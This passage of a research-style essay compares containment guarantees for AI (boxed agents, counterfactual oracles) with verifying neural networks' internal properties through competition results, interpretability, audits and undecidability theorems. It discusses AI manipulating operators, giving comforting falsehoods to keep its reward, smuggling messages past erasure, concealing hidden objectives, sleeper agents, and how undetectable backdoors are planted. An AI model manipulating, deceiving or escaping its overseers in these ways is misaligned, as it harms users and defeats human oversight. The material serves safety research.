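Cohen and colleagues assume the second statement. As preliminary evidence, they looked at ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard and found that successful agents tended to use larger neural networks for more complicated tasks. For example, an agent that had to track 3 quantities used a layer of 8 neurons, while two that tracked 24 used layers of 400 and 1,600. This is weak support because it compares unrelated tasks, whereas the assumption compares modelling a room with modelling the same room and the world around it.

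Another assumption is that the true description of the world is among the models BoMAI considers. This requires BoMAI to consider an enormous number of models, including simulations of the entire world, so nobody could run it. A further theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it asks for help less and less often. Cohen and colleagues hope that a practical AI could later use the features that make BoMAI safe.

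### Objections to the boxed agent

Cohen invited criticism in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, an online post about the design, and paid prizes for the best comments. One objection is that BoMAI still has a strong incentive to manipulate the operator, who sets the reward. Cohen agreed but argued that the manipulation wouldn't be catastrophic, so people could change the arrangement and try again, for example by adding a second person who watches the operator and can end the episode. Wei Dai replied that a manipulated operator might leave the room with harmful but extremely persuasive ideas and spread them. BoMAI would not have designed the ideas to spread, and Cohen thought an outcome as surprising as a catastrophe was unlikely without any effort towards it.

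The rewards also favour answers that sound right, as Paul Christiano pointed out. In one commenter's example, an operator describes some symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. BoMAI would say no even if the true answer was yes, because an operator who rushed to hospital would end the episode and its rewards. Cohen and colleagues suggested sending in a team that already knew how an earlier answer had failed, and having the team ask BoMAI for the best argument against its own next proposal. Each round should make the team harder to fool, but this would take many episodes and works only if the earlier mistakes did no lasting damage.

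The theorem doesn't specify how many episodes must pass before BoMAI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues expect it to learn early that rewards stop when the door opens, long before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. This is plausible but not part of the proof. One commenter noted that arguments about the limit depend on nothing going irreversibly wrong in the meantime, and an AI might need only one bad episode to cause a disaster.

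Dai won the largest prize, $120, for objecting that BoMAI's models are programs, and a short program could simulate a universe in which intelligent beings evolve. Those beings might supply accurate predictions until BoMAI relied on their program, then alter the predictions to influence our world. Cohen answered that a program that only predicts would be faster, and that the beings' program would lose weight with every false prediction. He told Christiano in a related exchange that there was perhaps a one in five chance that such programs would dominate at some stage, and conceded that this was too high. The published version weights programs differently, so that estimate no longer applies directly.

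### What these guarantees borrow from the box

Each internal guarantee in this section depends on a guarantee about channels, whereas trial division returns the right factors on any machine that runs it faithfully. The argument about Go requires that no information enters the computer except through x. The counterfactual oracle works only if erased answers stay hidden. Cohen wrote that BoMAI has no goals outside the room "if and only if the box is secure".

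Capping the reward makes a counterfactual oracle much less sensitive to leaks. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1 and that an honest answer scores 0.9 on average. A manipulative answer scores 0 if nobody reads it, but with probability q the erased answer leaks to somebody who then arranges a perfect score. Manipulation has the higher expected score only if q is greater than 0.9. Without the cap, if release were worth 10,000 to the oracle, a leak probability of about 1 in 11,000 would be enough to favor manipulation.

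The cap helps less against a subtle message. If an answer containing one still scores 0.899 when nobody reads it, the oracle loses almost nothing by including the message, so even a 2 per cent chance of a leak would make it worthwhile.

These designs need narrower channel guarantees than the general one, which covers every route out of the box for as long as the AI runs. The Go program needs protection only against incoming information. The counterfactual oracle needs its answer kept secret in runs where the system erases it, and a reward of 0 that nobody can later change in all other runs. BoMAI's room has to stay sealed only until the episode ends. None of these designs requires proof that the permitted answers are harmless to read, though the answers may still be wrong or damaging.

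A commenter asked Cohen whether it might be enough for the agent to believe that the box works, even if it doesn't. With BoMAI, this protection would be fragile because the agent's predictions become more accurate with experience. If actions outside the room could raise its reward within an episode, it might well find out.

### Reward and what a trained system pursues

The arguments about reward also assume that the AI tries to maximise it. BoMAI does so by definition, but a neural network may not. Training adjusts the network to make rewarded behaviour more common, so it may instead produce a network with some other goal that led to similar behaviour during training.

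Suppose developers train a network as a counterfactual oracle with a 1-in-100 chance of erasure, and it answers honestly except in one answer in 10,000, where it tries to influence its readers. In a million answers, about 100 would be manipulative, and the system would erase about one of them. That one answer's poor score, among roughly 10,000 erased answers, might barely change the network in training. The network would still manipulate people even though the reward was exactly as designed.

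A practical version of BoMAI could have the same problem. In the online discussion, Cohen noted that anyone who replaced its impossible calculations with workable ones would have to check whether the new version was still safe. He thought the most likely way for it to fail was through "optimization daemons", parts of a system that develop goals of their own.

The guarantee about inputs doesn't have this weakness, because it holds for every function of x, including whatever function training produces. A network trained only on games of Go may have learned a goal that nobody intended, but it still has no information about the people who run it. An oracle that has information about people lacks this protection, so its developers would have to find out what goals it has learned.

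## Can the internal properties of a trained neural network be verified?

Developers who want to find out what goals a network has learned can at least inspect every part of it. A trained network consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Anyone who has both can read every weight, run the network on any input and record every intermediate result.

A programmer who writes trial division has a reason for each step, and the proof of correctness follows those reasons. Training instead adjusts millions of weights a little at a time to reduce an error score, and leaves no record of what any weight is for. Each behaviour depends on many weights, which usually contribute to many unrelated behaviours as well. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) treats the "black-box nature" of language models as a fundamental obstacle to certifying them,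 even though no part of the calculation is secret.

A proof does not always need the missing explanation. A verifier can treat the network as a very long formula f and work out which outputs the formula can produce. As Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, define the problem, the verifier must decide whether an output property ψ holds for every input x in a chosen set X:

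ψ(f(x)) for all x in X.

A verifier normally checks a property by looking for a counterexample, an input in X that violates ψ. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A ReLU unit, a common building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with 0. Take a network with two such units and one input x between −1 and 1:

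y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that y never exceeds 1. The simplest method passes a range through the network instead of a single number. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, each unit's output lies between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges puts y between 0 and 2, which is correct but too weak to prove the property. The calculation doesn't account for both units depending on the same x, so it includes the impossible case where both output 1.

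Splitting the problem at x = 0 fixes this. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

A method called CROWN can prove the same property without splitting. It encloses each unit between straight lines. For inputs between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2, so

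y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels because the lines, unlike the ranges, show how each unit depends on the input. But the lines are still approximate, and at x = 0 they allow y to be as high as 1 when it is really 0. In a deep network these gaps accumulate from layer to layer, and eventually the verifier has to split after all.

### Scaling up the proof

Each unit whose input could be positive or negative gives two cases, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Vorobyov and Ilyushin note that the paper introducing the Reluplex verifier proved this kind of problem NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

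Most networks are easier to verify than the worst case, because once the bounds prove the property for a whole region of inputs, the verifier doesn't need to divide that region further. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, first adjusts the slopes of the lines to make the bounds as tight as possible, then splits regions only where the bounds are still too loose. It builds each split into the calculation of the bounds, so a graphics processor can handle large batches of cases at once.

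Memory then becomes the practical limit, since the standard software keeps the weights and the coefficients of the bounds on one processor. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided both between two processors and roughly halved the peak memory. But their method resorted to simple ranges for part of the calculation, and some bounds moved by more than 700 on a six-layer network. Another method, which divides only the weights, did not change the bounds and reduced peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks.

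### What verifiers could prove in 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 24 sets of problems, up from 16 the year before (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

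The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94 per cent), proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. It settled all of the problems involving networks with only about 4,000 parameters, which made up nearly a third of the total, and 91 per cent of the rest. The table shows its results on six of the sets.

| Network's task | Parameters | Property | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
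|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | About 4,000 | Same class throughout a region around a sentence's paraphrases | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advising aircraft on how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Ten rules about the advice | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying small images, with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class after slight changes to the pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same class after changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
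| Classifying small images, with a conventional network | 2.5 to 3.8 million | Same class after slight changes to the pixels | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying large photographs | 138 million | Same class after changes to between one pixel and all of them | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Other sets covered the stability of a drone's controller, the limits of a power grid, and whether a prediction changes in the right direction when its input changes. All of these properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs.

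The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. If only a few pixels of a photograph can change, most of the units in even a very large network may stay in the same state, so there are few cases to check separately. Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply quantities that both depend on the input, and because they use more kinds of curved function. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier. The designers had also removed the easiest problems, so the 62 per cent success rate applies to the harder ones.

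Relying on a verifier's proof means trusting the verifier, and several gave wrong answers. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth in the main track, for 94 wrong answers, and α,β-CROWN for one. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. However, the problems' designers had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples and warned that the set might not expose faulty verifiers. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, so there is some reason to doubt those 200 proofs. The organisers eventually want every tool to produce a proof that a separate program can check.

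Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact numbers while the network runs on a computer that rounds every result. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for checking counterexamples this year, but borderline answers can still depend on the software that runs the network.

The second-place verifier, Vibecheck, is some evidence that AI will speed up this work. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it settled 3,108 problems in the main track without penalties.

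### The distance to a language model

Large language models are transformers, so the third row of the table is the most relevant. A model with a trillion parameters is about 13 million times the size of the largest network in that row and about 7,000 times the size of the photograph classifier.

The set of inputs is also much larger. A robustness proof covers a small region around one image, but a proof that a language model never does something would have to cover every prompt. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³⁰ prompts of exactly 100 tokens, and people routinely use much longer ones.

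Some researchers settle for an upper bound on how often a model fails. If testers draw a million prompts at random from some source and see no failures, they can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate for prompts from that source is below about 3 in a million. Moon and Varshney describe several similar methods, including one that gives confidence intervals for failures in long conversations. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier estimates of rare behaviour came with no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes rigorous bounds instead.

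These bounds are useful for ordinary faults, although a bound of 3 in a million still allows 3,000 failures in a billion uses. They are much less useful for a model that misbehaves only when its input contains a rare signal or when it detects that it is not being tested.

### The missing formula

A larger and faster verifier would still need a property to prove. For robustness near an image x, the property is easy to write. Let c be the correct class and f_c the network's score for it. Then

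f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other class j and every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

Every symbol in the formula stands for an input, an output or a number that the engineer has chosen. No agreed formula exists for "has no aim of deceiving its users". To write one, somebody would have to define which patterns of activity in the network count as aims and which of those aims are deceptive.

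The obvious formal substitutes for honesty leave something out. A rule that the model must never state a falsehood would need a formal test of truth for any sentence. It would also forbid honest mistakes and allow answers that mislead by selecting true facts. A rule that the model must never assert something it internally represents as false is closer to what people mean by honesty, but it requires a definition of "represents as false".

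Researchers could train a small detector, called a probe, to recognise a model's internal representations of deception. A verifier might then prove that the probe's reading stays low for every prompt. But the proof would only be about the probe's reading, so it would still hold if the model deceived people in a way that was missing from the probe's training examples.

The sentence classifiers in the competition come closest to this problem. One of the two detects when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers had in mind European rules that require chatbots to disclose that they are machines. They wrote paraphrases of each question, turned each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. The verifier then checked whether the network gave the same answer everywhere in the box. A successful proof shows that the classifier will recognise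 any question inside the box, but not that every way of asking the question falls inside it or that the chatbot will answer truthfully.

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same competition. He argues that goals can go wrong in untested situations, and that only a statement about all situations can rule that out. He cites VNN-COMP as evidence that people can prove such statements about networks. The competition does show that people can prove statements of this form, but its properties were simple formulas, and most covered only small regions of inputs.

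His own plan requires a proof only about the control program that the superintelligence designs, which would be a much smaller network, and not about the superintelligence's goals. He accepts that even the absence of a catastrophe is hard to specify, because someone has to connect human concepts with the physical events that an AI system can influence.

### Proofs built from explanations

Another approach is to recover the explanation that training does not provide, by working out which algorithm a network's weights carry out. This is called *mechanistic interpretability*. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal, Kwa and colleagues tested whether such an explanation can shorten a proof of a model's performance.

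Gross and colleagues studied 151 small transformers that had learned to pick the largest of several numbers. If there are four numbers between 0 and 63, a brute-force proof requires running the model on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 16.8 million. Someone who knows how the model finds the largest number can group the inputs and check far fewer cases. They compared 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the model. More faithful explanations also gave tighter bounds on the model's accuracy.

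The main difficulty was the part of the model that the explanation left out. Each component contained small errors with no apparent pattern, and the proof had to assume that they all combined in the worst possible way. The allowances for these errors would add up in a larger model, where explanations are also less complete.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied a related idea to two real language models, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). It examined attention heads, the components that determine which other words the model draws on when it processes a word. Earlier researchers had labelled two heads in GPT-2 small as detectors of repeated words. Zhang and colleagues asked whether each head would keep attending most to the same word if the numbers representing the text changed slightly.

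At the smallest change tested, the first head kept its target in all 60 test sentences, but the second did so in only one. Looking only at the original sentences would not have revealed this difference. When the change was four times as large, the method could not certify either head.

However, the certified regions are tiny. For most of the changes that Zhang and colleagues used, the numbers moved only 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest different token. The region around a sentence therefore contains no other sentence, so the certificate doesn't cover changing a word. On GPT-2 medium, the calculation took about 45 minutes per example and certified 41 per cent of cases as stable, although a search for counterexamples found that up to 91 per cent could be.

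The results that span several layers are also weaker than the word "certified" suggests, because they rely on an error estimate obtained by sampling, which is not a proof. Zhang and colleagues multiply this estimate by 1.5 or 2 for safety. They call all their results sound, and they found no counterexample in 450 checks.

### Audits for hidden objectives

Researchers can also test inspection methods on a model in which somebody has planted a bad objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this when asked. They then gave the model to four teams who didn't know the objective.

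Three of the four teams found the objective. They had access to the model's weights and training data, and they combined conversations with the model, searches of the data, and a tool that breaks the network's activity into more recognisable features. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and failed. Later that year, in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic reported giving the same task to AI agents. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent.

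These results support giving auditors full access. They are weaker evidence that reading the network's internals made the difference, because the teams could search the training data, which included documents about the scoring errors. A goal that arose by accident would probably leave no such documents. The teams also had good reason to suspect there was something to find.

A clean audit can still lower the probability that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose 10 per cent of models have one, and that an audit finds it three times out of four and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability falls to

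(0.10 × 0.25) / (0.10 × 0.25 + 0.90) ≈ 0.027,

or about 2.7 per cent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the three-in-four figure comes from four teams and one model. A model that was good at hiding its objective from auditors would make the true detection rate lower, and nobody would know by how much.

Moon and Varshney class interpretability as empirical evidence. They cite "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to misbehave when a particular signal appeared. The behaviour survived standard safety training because the models could distinguish training from real use.

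### Undetectable backdoors

The objectives planted in these audits were hard to find, but nobody had designed them to be mathematically impossible to find. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed how to do that with a *backdoor*, a secret way to change any input slightly so that a classifier gives the answer its trainer wants. In their scenario, a customer pays a dishonest trainer to train the classifier, and the trainer plants the backdoor.

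The first method works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a backdoor, a component that checks the input for a valid signature and changes the answer if it finds one. A customer who can only run the classifier would have to forge a signature to find an input that triggers the backdoor, but a customer who reads the weights might notice the extra component.

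The second method hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The dishonest trainer draws those numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern. Distinguishing the two distributions would require solving continuous learning with errors, a problem cryptographers believe to be infeasible. If they are right, no efficient test can tell the backdoored network from one trained honestly.

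A fast verifier that never wrongly certifies a network as robust must therefore reject nearly all honest networks of the same type as the backdoored ones. It must reject every backdoored network, since a small change to an input can flip the answer. If it accepted a reasonable share of the honest networks, its verdicts would distinguish the two kinds, which no efficient test can do, by the theorem. This argument doesn't apply to a slow verifier that searches every case, but such a verifier may take too long to be practical.

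The theorem is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. The second method covers simple networks with a random first layer, and doesn't show whether anyone could hide a backdoor as completely in a large transformer trained in the usual way. The theorem also assumes that someone plants the backdoor on purpose. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce a cryptographic secret, so the theorem doesn't show that a goal learned by accident would be equally well hidden.

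Later work has extended both the attack and the defence. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic components into a transformer so that defenders can't trigger its backdoor even with full access to the weights. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser and colleagues showed that defenders can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. For example, if the correct answer is a linear function f of the input, then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. Instead of running the network on a suspicious input x, the user can pick a random r, run the network on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first, so the network never receives the input that the attacker prepared.

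That defence depends on the correct answers having a simple mathematical structure, and answers to questions in English don't have one. A more general defence is to supervise the training. If the customer supplies the random numbers and can check that the trainer used them, the trainer can't plant the second kind of backdoor.

### Evidence or guarantee

Researchers disagree about how reliable internal inspection will become. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that his company aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. He compared the goal to a brain scan for AI. Optimists argue that researchers have complete access to the network, can repeat any experiment exactly, and can use AI to do much of the work.

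Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current tools miss part of what a network is doing, and that failing to find deception is weak evidence of its absence. He still wanted to use interpretability as one safeguard among several. Moon and Varshney go further, arguing that no existing method that works on the model itself can give a universal guarantee.

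The two sides agree more about guarantees than these titles suggest. A tool that reliably detects most problems would be extremely valuable, but it would not show that a particular model has no aim of deceiving its users. To show that, researchers would need a definition of such an aim and a proof that covers every input.

Developers could also train networks to be easier to verify. VNN-COMP included image classifiers of this kind. The most accurate network in one group classified 85 per cent of test images correctly, but the verifier α,β-CROWN could prove only 60 per cent both correct and robust to tiny changes in the pixels. A narrower network in the same group classified 84 per cent correctly, and the verifier could prove 66 per cent both correct and robust. Across all six classifiers, the verifier failed to reach an answer within 1,000 seconds for 5 per cent of the images.

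## Do theorems or expert opinion show that one is harder?

The proofs and audits described so far succeeded or failed on particular systems. A few researchers have made the stronger claim that mathematics rules out a guarantee. In the best-known example, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible in principle because of limits on what any computer can calculate. If this is right, and no similar limit applies to internal properties, output channels would be harder to guarantee.

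### The harm checker

Alfonseca and colleagues describe a superintelligent machine as a program R that receives an input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world. They call the machine containable if a controller stops it whenever running R on D would harm people, and lets it run otherwise. The controller therefore needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether harm would result. The controller can't run the program to find out, because any harm would then have happened.

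Their proof relies on the *halting problem*, the problem of telling whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, running for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stopping if the prediction is "runs for ever". The procedure would therefore be wrong about that program, whichever prediction it made.

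Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I and then, if T ever stops, does something that harms people.
3. Running T harms nobody by itself, so HaltHarm harms people if and only if T stops on I.
4. The checker's verdict on HaltHarm therefore reveals whether T stops on I.
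5. This works for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect harm checker exists.

For example, let T go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists. It is nearly 300 years old, and nobody has proved it. The checker would have to settle the conjecture to give a verdict on this short program.

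Alfonseca and colleagues extend their argument from harm checking to containment by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program a general-purpose computer can run, and that at least one of its possible actions harms people. They conclude that containment is "incomputable", meaning that no single algorithm solves every case.

The proof is correct, but it has little to do with the routes out of a box. Step 3 assumes that T is isolated from the world while it runs, so the theorem doesn't cover heat, radio or any other unintended channel. The proof shows that what a program will do is undecidable, which is a question about the algorithm, despite the paper's title.

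### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a more general result in 1953. Rice's theorem concerns properties of what programs do, meaning which outputs they give for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program has it.

Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem too broadly when they say it covers any property that some Turing machines (simple mathematical models of computers) have and others lack. This is too broad because having fewer than 100 internal states is such a property, and anyone can check it by counting. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) correctly limits the theorem to properties that depend only on a program's input and output, not on how it is written.

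Many of the properties people want from an AI are of this kind. One example is the internal guarantee that a program correctly factors every number it can receive. Someone could write a program that first runs T on I, ignores the result, and then factors its number by trial division. That program factors correctly if and only if T stops on I. A procedure that could tell whether any given program factors correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, just as a harm checker would. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) uses the same construction for any rule that accepts or rejects an AI's outputs, and concludes that no procedure can decide, for every AI model, whether the model satisfies the rule.

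Rice's theorem thus applies to both the AI's behaviour and the container's, since the container is also a program. The theorem doesn't cover some internal properties, such as how many parameters a network has. It may also not cover an aim of deceiving people, because two systems could give the same answers for different reasons. But a property the theorem doesn't cover can still be undecidable. For example, whether a program ever reaches its fiftieth line is an internal property, but a programmer can put T in the first forty-nine lines, so that the program reaches the fiftieth only if T halts.

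*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* adds an argument from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Any logical system strong enough to reason about a general-purpose AI includes ordinary arithmetic, so if it is consistent, some true statements cannot be proved in it. An AI could therefore be safe even though the system contains no proof of its safety. This is possible, but the theorem gives no reason to think it is true of any particular AI, and a designer who wants a proof can choose a different design.

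### What the theorems leave open

These results show that no single procedure works for every program. An engineer needs a proof about only one program, and can write the program with that proof in mind. For example, trial division is provably correct even though no procedure can recognise every correct factoring program.

Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difference with *busy beavers*. Among Turing machines with n states that start on a blank tape and eventually stop, the busy beaver is the one that leaves the most symbols on the tape. No algorithm can identify busy beavers for every n. They explain that this doesn't rule out finding the busy beaver for a particular n, but the method needed becomes more complex without limit as n grows. In 2021, about 40 machines with five states were still unresolved. The Busy Beaver Challenge, an online collaboration, settled the five-state case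 in 2024 with a machine-checked proof. This shows that individual cases can be solved with effort, although a five-state machine is tiny and the problem had been open for decades.

Real computers also have limited memory, unlike Turing machines. A deterministic computer that receives no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself forever. In principle, an engineer could find out whether it stops by watching for a repeated state. In practice, even a computer with only 300 bits of memory has far too many possible states for that. Similarly, the verifiers in VNN-COMP ran out of time and memory but did not face an undecidable problem, because one pass through a neural network takes a fixed number of steps.

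Another way to avoid the limits set by the theorems is to let the checker reject programs it can't prove safe. Alfonseca and colleagues write that, at best, people will have to accept a small but positive error rate when deciding whether a machine is harmful. That is true of a checker that must give a verdict on every program, but its designers can choose which kind of error it makes. Suppose it accepts a program only if it finds a proof of safety within an hour, and rejects everything else. If its logic and specification are sound, it never accepts a harmful program, though it rejects some harmless ones. Compilers for many programming languages similarly reject some good programs because they can't establish that the program will never, say, treat a piece of text as a number.

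The checker would reject the Goldbach program, which would be no loss. But it might also reject every useful AI, and the theorems don't show how many useful programs would pass.

A container that only limits actions, like the one Moon and Varshney verified, doesn't have to determine what is harmful. The controller in the theorem must let every harmless program run, but a real container can block most of the harmless things an AI might do.

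Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They accept that formal verification works for restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling, but argue that a superintelligence built to deal with epidemics, poverty or climate change can't be restricted in that way. However, the restrictions can apply to the container rather than to the AI. The proof about seL4, for example, holds for any program that runs on it. Their objection is stronger for shell commands, where the container would have to check arbitrary programs or accept only those that come with a proof.

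As a compromise, Russell and colleagues suggest that if a container for AI systems in general proves too difficult, it may be better to design one AI and its container together. The containment strategy could then account for that AI's strengths and weaknesses.

### Yampolskiy's pessimism

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. He agrees that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs, and that people can fully verify a program as simple as one that plays noughts and crosses. He also reports the usual answer to Rice's theorem, that people get to design the AI. Stuart Russell said that if we had to control an intelligent machine that somebody had simply handed to us, it might as well have come from outer space, and "we would be toast".

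Yampolskiy thinks people will be in roughly this position. He notes that a leading machine-learning conference attracts more than 10,000 people, while a safety workshop there may attract up to 100, or about 1 per cent. He calculates that even if safety researchers are ten times as productive as the others, they have at most about a 9 per cent chance of building the first general AI. That leaves a 91 per cent chance of "having to deal with an arbitrary AI".

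The calculation is very rough. It treats the builder of the first general AI as a randomly chosen conference attendee, although a few large laboratories do most of the leading work and employ their own safety researchers. It also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem. An AI whose makers ignored safety is still one particular program, and there may or may not be a proof that it is safe.

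His practical point is better than his arithmetic, since companies choose designs for performance, not ease of verification. If people do end up with an AI that nobody designed to be provable, that is a reason to prove properties of its container instead. A passage that Yampolskiy quotes on the limits of verification comes close to this conclusion. It describes a module that restricts an agent's actions to a valid set as "marginally more feasible" than verifying the agent, and adds that such a module would work with any design. According to the same passage, however, nobody can reliably connect actions to their results in the world without a complete physical model.

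Yampolskiy also offers a proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. But a guarantee often doesn't require prediction. For example, the program that checks the factoring system's answers works even if nobody can predict them.

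Much of the disagreement comes from his standard of 100 per cent certainty, which he sets because he thinks partial safety is worthless when humanity's survival is at stake. No proof about a physical machine meets that standard, since every such proof rests on assumptions about hardware. He calls limits on an AI's capabilities a temporary measure at best. He expects that developers will have to build in good motives from the start, but he doesn't think anyone can prove that they have succeeded. His argument doesn't show that either kind of guarantee is harder than the other.

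### Systems that rewrite themselves

A further obstacle concerns AI systems that improve their own code. Suppose version 1 of an AI replaces itself only with a successor that it can prove safe, using a formal system F (a fixed set of axioms and rules of proof). Version 2 is to follow the same rule, also using F. Version 1 doesn't know what version 3 will look like. It knows only that version 2 will have a proof in F that version 3 is safe. To conclude that version 3 really will be safe, it needs the principle

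if F proves φ, then φ is true,

for every statement φ that version 2 might rely on.

A theorem by the logician Martin Löb implies that a consistent system F of this strength can't prove in general that whatever it proves is true. Löb showed that if F can prove "if F proves φ, then φ is true" for some statement φ, then F can also prove φ. If F could prove this principle for every statement, it could do so for "0 = 1", and it would then prove that 0 = 1, which a consistent system can't do. Gödel's closely related second incompleteness theorem shows that such a system can't prove its own consistency either.

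Russell and colleagues described the difficulty as gaining assurance about "functionally similar formal systems". They thought it was unclear whether anyone could overcome it, or whether other verification methods of similar strength would have the same problem.

A stronger logical system can prove that a weaker one is sound, so each version of an AI could use a slightly weaker system than the version before. But an AI that started with 100 such systems would run out after about 100 rewrites. People could instead approve each new version themselves. Like the AI, they would have to trust a logic without a proof from inside it, as engineers who use Dafny do, but people already accept that kind of trust for all of mathematics.

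The obstacle arises only if the successor's safety depends on its own future reasoning. If version 2 is just a faster way to factor numbers, version 1 can prove it correct directly. The obstacle also doesn't affect a fixed container. Moon and Varshney's theorem covers any sequence of actions, so it stays true however often the AI inside rewrites itself, provided that the AI can't rewrite the container. Here the mathematics does favour the container, because an internal guarantee has to survive every change to the algorithm, and a self-improving AI might make many changes that no person examines.

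### A survey of researchers

The theorems mostly apply to both sides, so expert judgement might be more informative. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research, and 53 took part between December 2024 and March 2025. Each rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5.

"Importance" was how strongly respondents agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" was how strongly they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. The table gives the average ratings for six areas, with the number of answers in brackets.

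| Research area | Type of safeguard | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing a model from copying itself out | External | 4.00 (4) | 2.75 (4) |
| Confidential computing and isolated environments | External | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) |
| Control mechanisms for untrusted models | External | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Understanding how language models reason, and the limits of that reasoning | Internal | 5.00 (3) | 3.50 (4) |
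| Eliciting latent knowledge (finding out what a model knows but doesn't reveal) | Internal | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) |
| Formal verification of AI systems | Internal | 3.82 (11) | 3.09 (11) |

These samples are far too small to show which side is harder. Weighted by number of answers, the three external areas average 3.47 for tractability and the three internal ones 3.22. Excluding control mechanisms and formal verification reverses the order, to 3.18 for external and 3.33 for internal. Different people also rated different areas, so a gap between two areas may reflect only who answered. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as directional.

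The questions don't quite match the comparison either. A field can make measurable progress in two years and still be far from a guarantee. The area that covers isolated environments mostly concerns keeping a model's weights and computations confidential and safe from tampering, which is a different task from confining the model.

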